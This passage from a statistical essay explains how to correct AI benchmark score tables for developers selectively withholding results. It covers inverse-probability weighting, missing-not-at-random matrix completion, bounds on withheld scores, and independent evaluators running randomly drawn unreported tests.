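Another approach applies to the whole fit the inverse weighting that Duan and colleagues use for averages. If p_it is the chance that a cell holds a score, the analyst minimises

Σ_i Σ_t d_it (y_it − m_it)² / p_it

where m_it is the fitted value. Schnabel and colleagues prove that, with the correct chances, this sum divided by the number of cells is an unbiased estimate of the average squared error over the whole table.

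The result depends on what the chances of publication take into account. For example, the earlier models of capability 3 score 80 or 100 equally often, so they average 90. Suppose developers publish 90 per cent of the 100s and 30 per cent of the 80s.

| Weights | Average of published scores |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| Inverse of the average chance at this capability (60%) | 95 |
| Inverse of the chance for each score (90% or 30%) | 90 |

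Weights based on capability don't correct for selective reporting here, because two equally capable models get the same weight even if one scored higher by chance. The method in the last row gives the right answer, but it requires knowing how publication depends on the score itself.

Schnabel and colleagues estimate the chances in two ways. The first is a logistic regression on observed features, with a separate level for each row and column. It assumes that, given these, a missing value has no influence on whether it is missing. The second method lets the chance depend on the value r:

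P(reported | y = r) = P(y = r | reported) · P(reported) / P(y = r)

The numerator comes from published data. The denominator is how common the value is among all cells, published or not, and estimating it requires a small random sample. In the example, scores of 100 make up 75 per cent of published scores, developers publish 60 per cent of all scores, and a random sample would show that half of all scores are 100. The formula then gives the correct value, 0.75 × 0.6/0.5 = 0.9.

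Schnabel and colleagues tested the second method on more than 300,000 song ratings from people who had chosen what to rate. Some of these people had also rated ten songs picked at random, and about 2,700 of those random ratings were enough to estimate the chances of a song being rated. Weighting reduced the mean squared error on the other random ratings from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller test on coat ratings, with the chances estimated by logistic regression, weighting reduced the error from 1.20 to 1.09. The datasets differ too much to compare the two methods directly, but the song result shows how useful a small random sample can be. The second method would need adapting for benchmarks, because a score of 60 can be excellent on one test and poor on another.

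Ma and Chen (2019), in *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion*, estimate each cell's chance of being reported from the pattern of blanks alone. They treat the table of reporting indicators as noisy data from a table of probabilities with a simple structure, such as blocks of similar rows and columns. This would suit score tables, where each developer tends to fill its own block of benchmarks. But they assume that each cell appears with its own probability, independently of everything else, and because the method doesn't use the scores, two cells in the same block get similar weights even if one score was lucky and the other was not. Their bound on the error of the weighted fit also shrinks with the fourth root of the table's dimensions, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rows and columns.

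The phrase "not at random" in Ma and Chen's title, like the keyword Su and colleagues use, does not mean that the method allows selection on the error. *Matrix Completion When Missing Is Not at Random* (2023) is about causal panels, where the blanks are the outcomes that treated units would have had without treatment. Nobody can see such an outcome and then withhold it. Agarwal and colleagues' work on causal matrix completion lets the blanks depend on the same unobserved factors as the outcomes, but not on the remaining noise.

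| Method | May reporting depend on the error? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabel and colleagues, logistic regression | No | Features that explain reporting |
| Schnabel and colleagues, chance by value | Yes, through the score | A small random sample |
| Ma and Chen | No | A simple pattern of blanks |
| Agarwal and colleagues | No | Factors that explain both outcomes and blanks |
| Heckman correction | Yes | Joint normality and, in practice, an instrument |

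Weights that ignore the error can make the bias worse. Suppose half of the cells have a 90 per cent chance of publication and half have a 10 per cent chance, with average published errors of 0.5 and 4.4 points as before. The unweighted average error is 0.9 points, because most published scores come from the first half. Weighting counts the two halves equally, which raises the average error to 2.4 points. Howe found the same effect in the simulation with an instrument, where the weighted method used the exact chances of publication given everything except the noise. Where data were scarce, the weighted method's 90 per cent intervals contained 43.1 per cent of new outcomes, compared with 64.4 per cent without weights.

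No weighting method works for cells that are never reported. If developers in the example never published an 80, every published score would be 100, and so would any weighted average of them. Weighting also can't fill in other companies' scores on an internal benchmark that a company runs only on its own models. Very small chances of reporting are almost as troublesome, because a score with a 2 per cent chance of being reported counts 50 times, and one odd result can dominate the fit. Schnabel and colleagues note that overstating the smallest chances can help, because it makes the estimates more stable, though it adds some bias.

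Researchers could compare all these corrections by taking a complete table and deleting scores according to a known rule, much as Schnabel and colleagues did with film ratings. Krumdick and colleagues ran 65 models on 163 tasks in a single framework and published the results, which would suit this test. Their main analysis leaves out reasoning models, so errors could behave differently in a table of current frontier models.

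### Bounds on withheld scores

Analysts who don't trust any model of reporting can instead calculate how much the withheld scores could change the result, assuming only a limit on how bad those scores might be. In the earlier example with weights of 10, 20 and 30, a developer published scores of 24 and 66 and withheld the score on benchmark 2. The published scores alone give a capability estimate of 2.22 and a predicted score of 44.4 on benchmark 2. If the withheld score is y, the estimate from all three scores is (2,220 + 20y)/1,400.

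| Assumption about the withheld score | Range for the capability |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100 | 1.59 to 3.01 |
| No higher than the predicted 44.4 | 1.59 to 2.22 |
| Also no more than 15 points below 44.4 | 2.01 to 2.22 |

The rival model in that example has a capability of 2.10, so even the narrowest range does not settle which model is more capable. The first model stays ahead only if its withheld score was above 36, which is 8.4 points below the prediction. With a typical error of 5 points, a reader might reasonably doubt that the score was that high.

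The width of the range depends on how many blanks are withheld results. If a developer ran 20 equally weighted benchmarks and withheld eight, and each withheld score is at most 15 points below its prediction, the model's average is at most 6 points below the estimate based on its published scores. But outsiders rarely know how many tests a developer ran. An average row in the main BenchPress table has 31 scores and 102 blanks, and treating every blank as withheld would widen the range to 11.5 points. That would be too wide to rank most neighbouring models. It would also be too cautious, because many of the blanks are for tests that nobody ran.

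These calculations treat the benchmark weights as known. If the analyst estimates them from the same table, every assumed score can also shift the weights and the estimated capabilities of other models. Finding the worst combination of assumed scores then means refitting the whole table many times, and each least-squares problem may have several local minima.

### Running the unreported tests

An independent evaluator can test for selective reporting by running some of the benchmarks with missing scores. The evaluator first predicts each of these scores from the published ones, then subtracts the prediction from the actual result. The differences should average about zero if reporting is unrelated to the errors, and less than zero if developers have withheld disappointing results. Existing checks, such as Epoch AI's repeats of GPQA Diamond, mostly cover scores that are already public.

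The number of runs needed depends on the spread of the differences. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of 4 points, with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² s² / 4² ≈ 0.49 s²

runs, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. BenchPress's typical miss would imply an s of about 6.8 if its errors were normal, but it also makes some very large errors, so 10 is a safer assumption. It is also about the size of the typical error in the fit by Ho and colleagues.

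| Assumed standard deviation | Unreported cells only | With a comparison group of reported cells |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8 points | 23 | 46 of each kind |
| 10 points | 50 | 99 of each kind |
| 15 points | 111 | 221 of each kind |

The comparison group matters because an evaluator's settings may produce lower scores than a developer's. If the evaluator tested only unreported cells, this difference would look like selective reporting. To measure the difference, the evaluator can rerun some reported tests and compare the results with predictions that leave out their published scores. These additional runs make about 200 a more realistic total than 50.

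These figures are for independent differences. If the evaluator runs five tests on each model and the differences within a model have a correlation of 0.3, the required number of unreported cells is 2.2 times as large. Running a random 100 questions from each benchmark, instead of all of them, adds a sampling error of at most about 5 points. This raises the required number of unreported cells from 50 to 62, but each run costs much less when a benchmark has thousands of questions.

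Krumdick and colleagues can use 16 well-chosen questions to predict a model's results on 112 unseen tasks to within 7 percentage points on average. Their method won't help here, because it predicts results from general abilities, and the evaluator is looking for departures from those predictions.

Many cells are blank for reasons other than a withheld score, which dilutes the average effect of selective reporting. Suppose a quarter of the blank cells have withheld scores that are 8 points below their predictions, while the rest are blank for harmless reasons. The average shift is then only 2 points, and detecting it takes four times as many runs. The evaluator could focus on tests that the developer probably ran, such as benchmarks it reported for its previous model and then dropped. This would make selective reporting easier to detect, but the average would apply only to that kind of blank.

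### Drawing tests at random

An evaluator who wants results for the whole table can randomly select which blank cells to test. The main BenchPress table has 8,568 blanks, so selecting each with a probability of 1 per cent would give about 86 runs. Expensive tests can have a lower probability, and a result selected with half the probability gets twice the weight. Because the evaluator sets the probabilities, the weights are known exactly and cannot depend on the error. Schnabel and colleagues call this the experimental setting, in contrast to the usual one, where analysts have to estimate the probabilities.

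A random sample would also help with the other corrections. It provides the frequencies that Schnabel and colleagues need to allow for publication that depends on the score. It acts as an ideal instrument, because drawing a score makes it available without changing its value. Howe lists deliberate randomness in data collection among the natural instruments in machine learning.

Eighty-six runs would be enough to look for a general pattern but not to correct individual models, since each model would have only about one new score. With a standard deviation of 10 points, estimating an average shift to within 4 points takes about 24 runs. An evaluator could spread those runs over all of one developer's models to estimate that developer's average shift, assuming the developer treats its models alike.

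Choosing benchmarks at random is less efficient than choosing them carefully if the only aim is to measure capability. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *Certifiable Evaluation*, choose benchmarks whose results are as informative as possible about tasks a model has not taken. Their intervals for unseen tasks were half as wide as those from randomly selected tasks. If widths shrink with the square root of the number of tests, random selection would need about four times as many tests to match that precision. An evaluator can recover part of the lost efficiency by giving informative benchmarks a higher chance of selection, as long as every cell has some chance of being selected and the analyst uses the corresponding weights.

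The evaluator also has to publish every result, and has to keep the draw secret until the runs are finished so that developers cannot tune their models to the chosen tests. Access to models and benchmarks is harder to guarantee. If a company can refuse a test after learning which benchmark was drawn, the chance of observing each score is no longer known, and the refusals may depend on the error as the original blanks did. The evaluator cannot run internal benchmarks unless their owners share them, and old models may no longer be available.
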